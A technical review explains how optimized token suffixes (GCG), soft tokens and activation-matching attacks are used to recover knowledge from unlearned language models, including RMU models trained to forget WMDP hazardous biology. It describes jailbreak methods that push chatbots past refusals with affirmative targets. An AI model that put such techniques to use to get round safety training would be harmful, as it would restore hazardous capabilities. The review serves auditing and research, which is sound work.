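# Optimized Token and Embedding Attacks on Unlearned Language Models

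## Unlearned language models and how their forgetting is tested

Machine unlearning is the practice of making a trained model lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that knowledge might be the contents of copyrighted novels, or biology that would help someone build a weapon. An unlearning method changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, until the model no longer answers questions on the topic. The knowledge may then be gone or only hard to reach. Researchers have tested this by attacking unlearned models through their inputs. Without changing the weights, they use an optimization procedure to find an odd string of text, or a string of vectors that corresponds to no text, that makes the model answer again. Such inputs do bring back some of the answers, but researchers still dispute what this proves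 about the weights.

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words and fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 32,000 entries in the models that most of these experiments use. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of real numbers that it looks up in a table. Hidden layers then transform these vectors in sequence, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The intermediate vectors are called activations. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. To produce an answer, a program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

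Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the token that came next in the training text. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of that probability. Its gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and steepness with which the loss changes when the weight moves a little. Gradient descent uses this to adjust the weights in many small steps that reduce the loss. The same computation can also produce a gradient for every number in the input embeddings, and the attacks use these gradients.

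### What unlearning aims at

Unlearning splits the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. Ideally, it produces the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Under the strict definition in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), unlearning is exact if the new weights follow the same probability distribution as retrained weights, taken over the randomness in both procedures. Matching a retrained model's outputs on a finite list of prompts does not meet that definition. Three models therefore matter in any test: the original model before unlearning, the unlearned model, and a never-trained model, which is comparable but had no training data containing the knowledge in question.

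Retraining from scratch meets the standard by construction, but it is rarely affordable. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights took more than 184,000 GPU-hours to train, while the paper's own unlearning method took about one. It can also be hard to know what to leave out when retraining, because a fact may have reached the model through documents that nobody can list. Xu and colleagues point out that a convenient forget set can omit some of these documents.

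Practical methods instead fine-tune the original model, which means training it a little further, on a loss that stands in for the real aim. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes approximate unlearning, which removes the data's influence in a statistical sense akin to differential privacy, from heuristic unlearning, which aims only to stop the model from generating forget-set content. Researchers often use "approximate" for both. None of the four methods described next comes with a proof that the weights end up near those of a retrained model. A low loss shows only that the model's outputs or activations on the forget set have changed.

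### Four ways of changing the weights

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. For a question $x$ and answer $y$ from the forget set, write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer. Gradient ascent minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

in the hope of undoing the steps by which the model learned the answer. The trouble is that the logarithm has no floor. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show for a simple classifier that the gradient keeps a constant size even on examples already forgotten, so the weights go on drifting at a steady rate. In their experiments on language models the general abilities of the model soon fell to zero and its output became gibberish. Forgetting itself improved only for a short while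 before it, too, got worse by comparison with a retrained model. They call this catastrophic collapse.

Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), borrows from methods that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected half. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the original model and a positive constant $\beta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

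Differentiating the NPO loss gives the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities. At the start $r=1$ and the weight is 1, so the two methods begin identically. With $\beta=1$, the weight falls to about 0.02 for an answer whose probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that NPO drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes NPO as a stabilized form of gradient ascent. However, when Łucki, Wei and colleagues applied plain NPO to hazardous knowledge in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), their models diverged quickly,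 and they had to add a second loss that rewards correct answers on the retain set.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) ignores the answers and works on activations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, choose one hidden layer and fix a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1. They then minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_{\text{unl}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M_{\text{unl}}(t)-M_{\text{orig}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

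Here $M_{\text{unl}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{orig}}(t)$ are the activations of the unlearned and the original model at token $t$ in that layer, $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$, $c$ sets how large the misdirected activations should become, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term drives activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector. The second keeps activations on harmless text, in practice Wikipedia articles, close to their original values. For Zephyr-7B, the open model used in much of this literature, the chosen layer is the seventh, and training updates only that layer and the two before it. The direction of $\mathbf{u}$ matters little. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice, but Li and colleagues dropped this step after finding that the unlearning came from the size of the activations.

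Łucki and colleagues describe the result as something like a switch that a hazardous term in the prompt turns on. The distortion then affects every token after the term, and the model writes gibberish. Because most layers keep their old weights, the knowledge may still be there behind the noise. Li and colleagues themselves allow that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

The fourth method comes from Eldan and Russinovich, who wanted Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books. They rejected simply reversing the loss. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalizing "Harry" mostly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". And if the model has learned that Harry's best friends are Ron and Hermione, making "Ron" less likely only makes "Hermione" more likely. Instead, they needed a plausible substitute for each token, the one that a model not trained on the books would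 have predicted.

They estimated these substitutes in two ways and combined them. First they trained the model further on the books, which gave a "reinforced" model with an exaggerated tendency towards Potter-related continuations, and lowered the logit of every token that the extra training had raised:

$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{orig}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{orig}}\right),$$

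where each $v$ is a vector of logits, $\alpha$ is 5 and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. They also had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compile about 1,500 names and expressions from the books with bland replacements ("Quidditch" became "Skyball"), and recorded what the original model predicted on the translated text. In the combined version these predictions take the place of $v_{\text{orig}}$ in the formula. About 150 steps of fine-tuning then taught the model to give the generic predictions on the untranslated text. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to nothing measurable within 120 steps, and that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. The training changes what follows a mention of Harry Potter. Nothing in the loss requires that the plot itself leave the weights.

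### Three test beds

Eldan and Russinovich tested their model with 300 prompts built from passages of the Harry Potter books. Its familiarity score for the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its accuracy on a standard set of science questions fell only from 44.0% to 41.4%. They found a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools. They warned that such tests could miss more adversarial ways of extracting information, so they published the model and invited others to try. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) did so in *Soft Prompt Threats*, using 55 questions about the books, generated by GPT-4 and reviewed by hand, each with a short answer that a keyword search can detect. The test is small, so each question is worth 1.8 percentage points. There is also no never-trained model for comparison, because nobody has retrained Llama 2 without every page that mentions Harry Potter.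 A correct answer might therefore be left over from the novels or from an encyclopedia article about them that was never in the forget set.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, removes that ambiguity by using invented knowledge. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 make up 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, covering details such as birthplaces, prizes, parents' professions and book titles. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors are fictitious, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere, and producing a comparison model that never saw the forgotten authors takes only one more round of fine-tuning, on the remaining authors. These advantages have made TOFU what *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto test bed for unlearning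 in language models. Its weakness is that it is less realistic. Facts learned in a short fine-tuning run on tidy question-and-answer pairs may be stored differently in the weights from facts seen in many forms over months of training, and may be easier or harder to remove.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests real, dangerous knowledge. Experts wrote its 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. The questions cover precursors and neighbors of sensitive information, and the experts filtered out the sensitive information itself so that publishing the benchmark would not help an attacker. Li and colleagues apply RMU only to the biology and cybersecurity parts. Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%.

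| Zephyr-7B | Original model | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |

MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge, used here to check whether unlearning harms other abilities. The overall score barely changes, but the model loses virology altogether, including material that a student might legitimately want. On WMDP, the gap between the original and the unlearned model is the accuracy an attack could recover. It is over 32 points in biology but only 16 in cybersecurity, and Łucki and colleagues concentrate on biology because results on the smaller gap are volatile. With 1,273 biology questions, guessing would vary by about 1.2 points between runs, so the unlearned model's 31.2% is low but still distinguishable from chance.

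### How answers are scored

Evaluators usually measure accuracy on WMDP by giving the model a multiple-choice question, comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, and taking the most probable letter as the answer. This comparison can detect a slight preference for the right option even when the model would have refused or produced noise. Łucki and colleagues use the measure because it is therefore sensitive to leftover knowledge, but a high score does not guarantee that the model can write even one usable sentence.

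Scoring an answer to an open-ended question requires comparing it with a reference answer. ROUGE-1, a measure developed for judging summaries, counts the words the two share. To approximate accuracy on TOFU, Maini and colleagues use ROUGE-L, a related measure based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Both measures reward matching phrasing as well as correct facts. If the reference is "She was born in Lisbon in 1962" and the model writes "She was born in Madrid in 1962", six of the seven words match and the score is 0.86, even if the question asked only for the city, which the model got wrong.

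Schwinn and colleagues add a measure for repeated attempts. An unlearned model that reveals a secret on the fortieth try has revealed it, they argue, so a test should not stop at the first. For $n$ questions, let $R_i$ be the set of responses that the model gives to question $i$ over $m$ attempts, and $a_i$ the correct answer. The cumulative success rate is

$$CU=\frac{\left|\{\,i : a_i\in R_i\,\}\right|}{n}.$$

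$CU$ is the share of questions that the model answers correctly at least once in $m$ attempts, and it depends heavily on $m$. An answer with a 5% chance of appearing on any one attempt will almost certainly appear within a hundred, and random guessing on a four-option test would reach 94% after ten attempts, so the measure makes sense only for open questions. Even then, an evaluator needs an answer key to pick out the one correct response among a hundred, and a person who does not know the answer would have to guess which one it is. Schwinn and colleagues also report a cumulative form of ROUGE-1 and say they take the minimum over the responses. This is an odd choice for a worst case, since the response with the most overlap leaks the most.

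### Who can attack, and what a recovered answer would show

The attacks use gradients, so they require white-box access, meaning the ability to read a model's weights and activations and to compute derivatives through them. A company's own auditors have this access, as do outside evaluators whom the company lets in and anyone who downloads a model with open weights. Schwinn and colleagues stress that open-weight models run on consumer hardware, where no provider can monitor the inputs. Li and colleagues designed RMU for a weaker attacker, a customer who uses the model through a provider's interface and receives output tokens and logits but no activations. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that white-box tests therefore go beyond what RMU was designed to withstand, but they argue that these tests are a better guide to what the weights contain, and note that capable open models are making the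 stronger attacker realistic.

Whether an attacker can extract an answer from an unlearned model is easily confused with whether the answer is still stored in its weights. For someone worried about weapons, the attacker's success is what matters. Łucki and colleagues therefore consider unlearning for safety a failure if even one method recovers substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by changing them with data that has little to do with the topic. For someone who has demanded the deletion of personal data under privacy law, storage matters even if no one ever extracts the data.

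An unlearned model's outputs don't always show whether its weights still contain the knowledge. The knowledge may remain even though ordinary prompts fail to elicit it, which Xu and colleagues call behavioral suppression. An attacker may also get the right answer from a model that no longer contains it, because the optimized input supplied the information. Feng and colleagues raise this objection against several published attacks. The objection is strongest when the input was optimized to produce the forgotten text or something close to it.

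## The target an attack is optimized to produce

All of these attacks solve the same kind of optimization problem. The attacker takes an unlearned model, leaves its weights $\theta$ as they are, and adds an adversarial input $a$ to a question $x$. A loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's response is from a target $t$ of the attacker's choosing, and the attacker adjusts $a$ to make that loss small. Schwinn and colleagues distinguish two versions:

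$$\begin{aligned}
\text{individual:}\quad & \min_{a_i}\ \mathcal{L}\big(M_\theta(x_i\oplus a_i),\,t_i\big)\quad\text{for each question } i,\\
\text{universal:}\quad & \min_{a}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(M_\theta(x_i\oplus a),\,t_i\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $M_\theta$ is what the model computes from its input, and $\oplus$ concatenates two inputs. An individual attack finds a separate input for each question, while a universal attack finds one input that has to work for all $N$ questions. The input can be ordinary tokens or soft tokens, which are vectors that the attacker sets freely and that match no word in the vocabulary.

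When the target is a text with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$, the usual loss is the one that training uses, summed over the target's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\pi_\theta\big(t_j\mid x\oplus a,\ t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}\big).$$

A loss of 0.05 means the model would write the whole target with a probability of about 95%. The sum stops at the last token of the target, so whatever the model writes after that does not affect the loss.

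The adversarial input can also go before the question, where it can change the activations on the question. An input placed after the question can't do this, because information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. Schwinn and colleagues put theirs after the question and don't optimize the question's own embeddings, because doing so risks overfitting and worse text. Łucki and colleagues put theirs before the question, because RMU starts to distort activations as soon as a hazardous term appears in the question.

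### One question, four runs

One of the 55 Harry Potter questions asks for the name of the village near Hogwarts, which is Hogsmeade. Without an attack, the unlearned Llama 2 model placed Hogwarts in a "Harry Snow" series and wrote that the village's name is not explicitly mentioned. An attacker could choose any of these targets for it:

| Kind of target | Target for the village question | What the attacker needs besides the unlearned model |
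|---|---|---|
| Opening phrase | "Indeed, the village is named" | Only the question |
| Answer | "The village is named Hogsmeade" | The answer |
| Internal activations | The original model's activations on the question | The original model or a close substitute |
| False answer | "The village is named Hogsbridge" | An invented name |

The opening phrase is the only one of these targets that suits someone who wants to learn the name and has only the unlearned model. Schwinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write a suitable opening for each Harry Potter question, and checked by hand that none gave the answer away. On TOFU they used "Sure, the answer is" every time. After optimizing the soft tokens, they had the model generate 100 more tokens following the question, the soft tokens and the opening phrase. In the village example, it generated "Hogsmeade". That name is in neither the question nor the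 target, so the soft tokens were not optimized to produce it. This is fairly good evidence that the weights still connect the name with Hogwarts. It is weaker evidence that the soft tokens caused the model to produce the name, because the opening phrase was already in the text and might have been enough without them.

If the target is the answer, the attacker must already know it, so the attack is useless to someone who has never heard of Hogsmeade. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) use such targets in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* and acknowledge this limitation, although they think that knowing part of the text might be enough. An auditor does know the answer, and can use the attack to test how hard it is to make the model write it. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) optimize a suffix of ordinary tokens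 in this way, so that the model's response contains the forgotten fact. If the auditor optimizes the suffix on the village question alone, a success may mean very little, because nothing in the loss prevents the search from putting "Hogsmeade" in the suffix, where the model only has to copy it.

For some unlearned models, optimizing an attack to produce the right words is not enough. Łucki and colleagues gave an RMU model a hazardous question followed by partial correct responses of various lengths, and it still continued with gibberish. Neither an opening phrase nor the first words of the answer undoes the distortion in the model's activations, so they made the activations themselves the target.

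To apply the approach of Łucki and colleagues to the village question, an attacker would run the original Llama 2 on the same text, record the activations in some of its layers, and search for an input that brings the unlearned model's activations close to these. The attacker doesn't need to know the name, but the original model must be able to produce it, because a perfect match would also reproduce that model's mistakes. Łucki and colleagues assume access to the original model, or to an equivalent that the attacker makes by fine-tuning the protection away. Anyone with either model could ask it for the name, so this target is mainly useful for testing. A success would suggest that the layers after the matched ones can still turn the original activations into an answer. But those activations may already encode "Hogsmeade", in which case the search has copied the name from the original model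 into the unlearned one. In the attack that Łucki and colleagues ran, the target also includes the first ten tokens of the original model's response, which may contain the answer too.

### Forcing a false answer

Suppose the attacker keeps the question, the search procedure and the number of soft tokens, but changes the target to "The village is named Hogsbridge", a village that isn't in the books. If the search still reaches a low loss, the model will write "Hogsbridge" as readily as it wrote "Hogsmeade", and nobody would conclude that its training data mentioned Hogsbridge. The run with the true answer minimized the same loss by the same method, so its success is weak evidence that the model retained the name unless the false answer is harder to force.

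Bayes' rule makes this precise. A success multiplies the odds that the weights store the answer by

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{stored})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{not stored})}.$$

If an attack could force a model to output 99% of the texts it had stored and 98% of texts it had never seen, the ratio of the two rates would be 1.01, and a success would barely change the odds that a text was stored. Soft-token attacks seem to be roughly this uninformative. Chen and colleagues found that soft tokens can force even strings of random characters, which no model could have stored.

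Optimized inputs can also override a model's correct judgments. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) describes soft prefixes, optimized with the weights frozen, that make a model call valid arguments invalid. The training examples included only arguments that the model had judged correctly without a prefix. When the prompt was rephrased, the prefixes still flipped 72% of judgments from valid to invalid. The training objective did not discourage a general preference for answering "invalid", so the prefixes may have produced little more than that preference.

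A false answer makes a fair comparison only if it resembles the true one. If a question mentions "Hogwarts" and the true answer is "Hogsmeade", then "Hogsbridge" is a good false answer because it also begins with "Hog" and is about as long. If the false answer were "Birmingham", the true one might be easier to elicit just because the question already contains "Hog". Even a well-matched pair would be weak evidence on its own, so an auditor would want many questions with several false answers for each.

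Known text can be a useful target when there is a model never trained on that text to compare with. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a model with a billion weights on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, and another of the same size on the web text alone. Their design gathers what is specific to the books in a known subset of the first model's neurons, which can be switched off. They then searched for short strings of ordinary tokens that made each model reproduce text from the books, and divided the length of the reproduced text by the length of the shortest string that worked. A high ratio means that a few tokens brought out a long passage, so most of the passage must have come from the weights. With the neurons switched off, the first model's ratios were comparable to those of the model trained only on web text.

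This comparison tests whether the attack needs a longer input to force text the model has not learned, rather than whether it can force the text at all. Ordinary tokens may suit this test better than soft tokens. Chen and colleagues consider token searches weaker at forcing a completion and suggest that they might therefore make better audits.

### Fluent answers that are wrong

Using an opening phrase as the target avoids supplying the answer, but it makes a refusal or an admission of ignorance unlikely, whether or not the model retains the name. The only natural continuation of "Indeed, the village is named" is a name, so a model that has lost "Hogsmeade" will tend to write another plausible one in the same assured tone. The loss is computed only on the opening phrase, so it is the same whether the name that follows is right or wrong.

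The attacked replies that Schwinn and colleagues print can mix correct answers with invented details. One correctly names the village as Hogsmeade but places it near "the enchanted forest of the same name", which does not exist in the books. Asked for the name of the three-headed dog, the model gave an emoji, then more emoji as the dog's names in the second and third books, and finally Fluffy. Both replies pass a keyword search. Schwinn and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test whether aiming for an affirmative opening makes the model invent more.

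Łucki and colleagues studied a related problem in RMU models. They could easily optimize a prefix that restored coherent, confident replies to WMDP questions, but the replies were often wrong. To examine this, they used 24 prefixes of varying strength, generated 50 tokens after each question, and measured the perplexity of the output under the original model. Perplexity is lower for text that is more predictable to the model, so it is a rough measure of fluency. In the chat format, the prefixes with the most fluent output varied widely in accuracy, and the most accurate prefixes did not always produce the most fluent output. Some prefixes restored the model's preference for the correct answer letter, but its written replies remained hard to read.

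A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee a fluent reply, and neither guarantees a correct answer, so an evaluator has to check answers against an answer key. Studies of attacks on chatbots often count replies that contain no refusal, but that method would count an unlearned model's guesses as knowledge.

### Testing on questions the attack has not seen

With a universal attack, unlike an individual one, the evaluator can optimize one input on some of the questions and measure accuracy on the others. Suppose the training questions ask about Harry's godfather and Hagrid's spider, with the answers as targets, and the resulting input also makes the model name the village, Hogsmeade. "Hogsmeade" was never part of the loss, so the search had no direct way to write it into the input. This split therefore fixes much of the problem with using answers as targets. When the targets are opening phrases,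 it shows whether the input works on questions it wasn't optimized on. Schwinn and colleagues trained universal attacks on as little as a quarter of their Harry Potter questions, and the best of these did almost as well on the remaining questions as an attack tested on its own training questions.

Yuan and colleagues varied how similar the questions used to optimize a suffix were to the questions used to test it. They used NPO to make ten copies of Llama 3 8B forget ten different subjects from a benchmark of facts about famous people. They then optimized suffixes on the test questions themselves, on new questions about the same subject, or on questions about other subjects. The largest gain, 15.25 ROUGE-L points, came when the attacker had both the unlearned model and the test questions. Gains shrank as the questions used for optimization became less similar to the test questions, but the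 suffixes still did better than attack questions that GPT-4 wrote. Suffixes optimized on the original model worked nearly as well as those optimized on the unlearned one.

The paper's headline result is that attacks recover forgotten knowledge in 55.2% of questions. The gain over the score before any optimized attack is more informative, because that forget-set score was already about 40 in the paper's other tests of NPO on this model.

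Łucki and colleagues optimized their prefixes on only six WMDP questions, which the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had answered incorrectly. Memorizing all six could add less than half a percentage point to the score on the whole biology test.

Even so, accuracy on unseen questions can rise for more than one reason. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model with a billion weights on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then used this model to optimize a prefix on seven of the questions. When they gave the same prefix to the original model, its accuracy on the whole test rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that an optimized prefix can inject knowledge. However, seven questions could hardly have supplied the answers to hundreds of others, so the prefix may instead have made the model better at multiple-choice questions in general. Either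 way, the original model had not undergone unlearning, so a similar rise in an unlearned model need not mean that the attack has reversed the unlearning.

A split is also less strict if the questions are similar. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. Its accuracy improved on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess, and a universal input could exploit the same patterns.

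## Searching for adversarial tokens, and why the first searches failed on WMDP

After choosing a target, an attacker must still find the input. Gradient descent works for soft tokens because each step can change every number in their vectors slightly. Ordinary tokens are harder to search because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "car". The attacker has to jump from one token to another, but a gradient describes only what happens near the starting point. Trying every combination is also infeasible, since twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about $10^{90}$ different strings.

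The standard search for such strings is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to attack chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. They append a suffix to the request and optimize the suffix until the reply begins with an affirmative phrase such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. Those chatbots could already write the rest, so the suffix only had to get them past the refusal. The same search failed when researchers first tried it on a model unlearned for WMDP.

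### One step of GCG

GCG represents the token at position $i$ by a one-hot vector $e_i$, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary: a 1 for the token that is there and 0 for all the others. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table $\Phi$ gives the token's embedding $z_i$. The loss is therefore a smooth function of the entries of $e_i$, even though only one-hot vectors correspond to real text, and its gradient has an entry for every token $v$:

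$$\left[\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}\right]_v=\Phi_v\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}.$$

To a first approximation, replacing the current token $w$ by $v$ changes the loss by $(\Phi_v-\Phi_w)\cdot\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial z_i$. The part with $\Phi_w$ is the same for every replacement, so the entries of the gradient rank all 32,000 of them at once. In their slides, Wang, Zou and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, describe each entry as the influence of putting in "a little bit of" a token. But a real substitution puts in the whole token, and they warn against trusting the approximation too far. GCG uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist:

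1. Compute the gradient for every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, list the $k$ tokens with the most negative entries. Zou and colleagues use $k=256$ and a suffix of 20 tokens, which leaves 5,120 of the 640,000 possible substitutions.
3. Draw 512 of these at random. Each gives a new suffix that differs from the current one in a single token.
4. Run the model on all 512, compute the actual loss of each, and keep the suffix with the lowest.

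The search then repeats from the new suffix, for 500 steps in their main experiments. The published algorithm keeps the best of the 512 candidates even if it is worse than the suffix it replaces, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

A toy example shows why step 4 matters. Suppose the suffix has one token with a two-dimensional embedding $(z_1,z_2)$, and the loss is $(z_1-1)^2+9(z_2-1)^2$. The current token's embedding is $(0,0)$, where the loss is 10 and the gradient is $(-2,-18)$.

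| Token | Embedding | Predicted change in loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "!" (current) | (0, 0) | 0 | 10 |
| "red" | (1, 3) | −56 | 36 |
| "lamp" | (2, 1) | −22 | 1 |
| "seven" | (1, 0.5) | −11 | 2.25 |
| "the" | (−1, 0) | +2 | 13 |

With $k=3$, the shortlist is "red", "lamp" and "seven". The gradient ranks "red" first, but "red" overshoots the minimum and more than triples the loss. The search chooses "lamp" because it has the lowest exact loss of the three. A soft token could move to $(1,1)$, where the loss is zero. Rounding that point to the nearest real token would give "seven", which is worse than "lamp", so solving the continuous problem first and converting the result to text isn't a reliable shortcut.

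The same difficulty occurs with real models. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with PEZ and GBDA, two methods that optimize a continuous stand-in for the text. On the chatbot Vicuna-7B, GCG made the model write an exact target string in 88% of cases, while PEZ and GBDA never did. AutoPrompt, an older method that also checks candidates exactly, succeeded in 25%. The main difference is that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance at each step, whereas GCG compares candidates across all positions. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded in 57% of cases and AutoPrompt in 3%.

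A universal attack, which uses one suffix for many requests, needs only a small change to the search. The search sums the gradients and losses from several requests, and it adds a new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 harmful requests this way, and it worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2.

### Two questions on Yi-34B

Li and colleagues used GCG to test their unlearning method, called CUT (contrastive unlearn tuning) in the early version of their paper. That version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice. They applied CUT to Yi-34B, an open chat model with 34 billion weights, and its accuracy on the WMDP biology test fell from 76.3% to 30.9%.

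For the attack, the researchers took one question from the biology test and one from the cybersecurity test. They reworded both so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. They also dropped the four answer options, because GCG needs a target several tokens long. The target was an opening phrase that restated the question, and the suffix had 20 tokens. On the original model, GCG found a working suffix for each question in under 50 steps. On the unlearned model, it ran for 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on an Nvidia A100 data-center chip, and the output was still gibberish. The biology reply was unreadable characters, and the cybersecurity reply was broken English about errors.

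Li and colleagues call the experiment qualitative and take it as a sign that the unlearning withstands optimization pressure. This is weak evidence, because an attack that worked on half of all questions would still fail on both of two randomly chosen questions a quarter of the time. The replies printed for the original model also stop before giving any detail, so readers can't check whether they were correct.

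The comparison with the original model is also of limited use, because the suffix had a different task there. In the original model, it had to overcome a refusal, and the activations on the question were intact. In the unlearned model, it had to repair distorted activations, but it came after the question and so could not change the activations on the hazardous words themselves. The search may also have had the wrong target. RMU models can continue writing gibberish even after the opening of a correct answer, so a search that fully reached its target might still have recovered nothing.

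The model's size may also have made the search harder. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG succeeds less often on larger models, and suggests that the search gets stuck because their loss landscapes are more complicated. But size can't be the main reason here, because the search succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, which is just as large.

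### Why an RMU model gives GCG little to work with

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, offer a mathematical explanation. Let $h(x)$ be the activations in the layer that RMU steers, $g$ everything the model computes after that layer, and $\mathcal{J}$ the attacker's loss. RMU trains the model to turn activations on hazardous text into the fixed vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$. Dang and colleagues assume that it has succeeded for every token in the text, up to a small random error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$:

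$$h(x)=c\,\mathbf{u}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}.$$

The gradient that GCG uses to rank substitutions is then

$$\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{J}\big(g(h(x))\big)\approx\nabla_{e_i}(\mathcal{J}\circ g)(c\,\mathbf{u}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}).$$

The researcher sets $c$ and $\mathbf{u}$ before the unlearning starts, so neither depends on the tokens in the prompt. If $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ were exactly zero, swapping one token for another would not change $h$. The later layers would receive the same vector for every suffix, and every entry of the gradient would be zero. Dang and colleagues conclude that as the unlearning becomes more accurate, the gradient approaches zero for all tokens, and GCG can no longer use it to separate good substitutions from bad ones.

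Their measurements give the assumption some support. In Zephyr-7B, with RMU applied at the seventh layer, activations on the WMDP forget texts point almost exactly along $\mathbf{u}$ when $c$ is large. The assumption is less plausible when RMU is applied at deeper layers. From about the eleventh layer on, activation norms already exceed the usual value of $c$, the training loss does not converge, and unlearning works poorly.

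Even where the assumption holds, the last step of the argument doesn't strictly follow. A small error can have a much larger derivative. For example, $0.001\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. A small gradient also doesn't stop GCG, which uses only the order of the gradient's entries. If every entry shrank to a millionth of its size, GCG would shortlist the same 256 tokens. The shortlist becomes useless only when rounding errors or the erratic part of $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ determine the order. If $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ were zero, better gradients wouldn't help, because all 512 candidates in step 4 would have the same loss.

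Dang and colleagues did not run GCG themselves. They cite the Yi-34B experiment as implicit confirmation, but the derivation does not directly cover the method in the early version of Li and colleagues' paper. CUT trains activations on hazardous text towards

$$M_{\text{orig}}(t)+c\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{control}},$$

where $M_{\text{orig}}(t)$ is the original model's activation at token $t$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{control}}$ is the difference between its activations on "You are a novice at" a topic and on "You are an expert at" it. The second term is a constant once the topic is fixed, but the first still changes with the tokens. A perfectly trained CUT model would therefore pass on information about the suffix that a perfectly trained RMU model would block. Something else must have contributed to the failure on Yi-34B, perhaps the position of the suffix or simply the distance between the shifted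 activations and anything the later layers could use.

### Gradient masking

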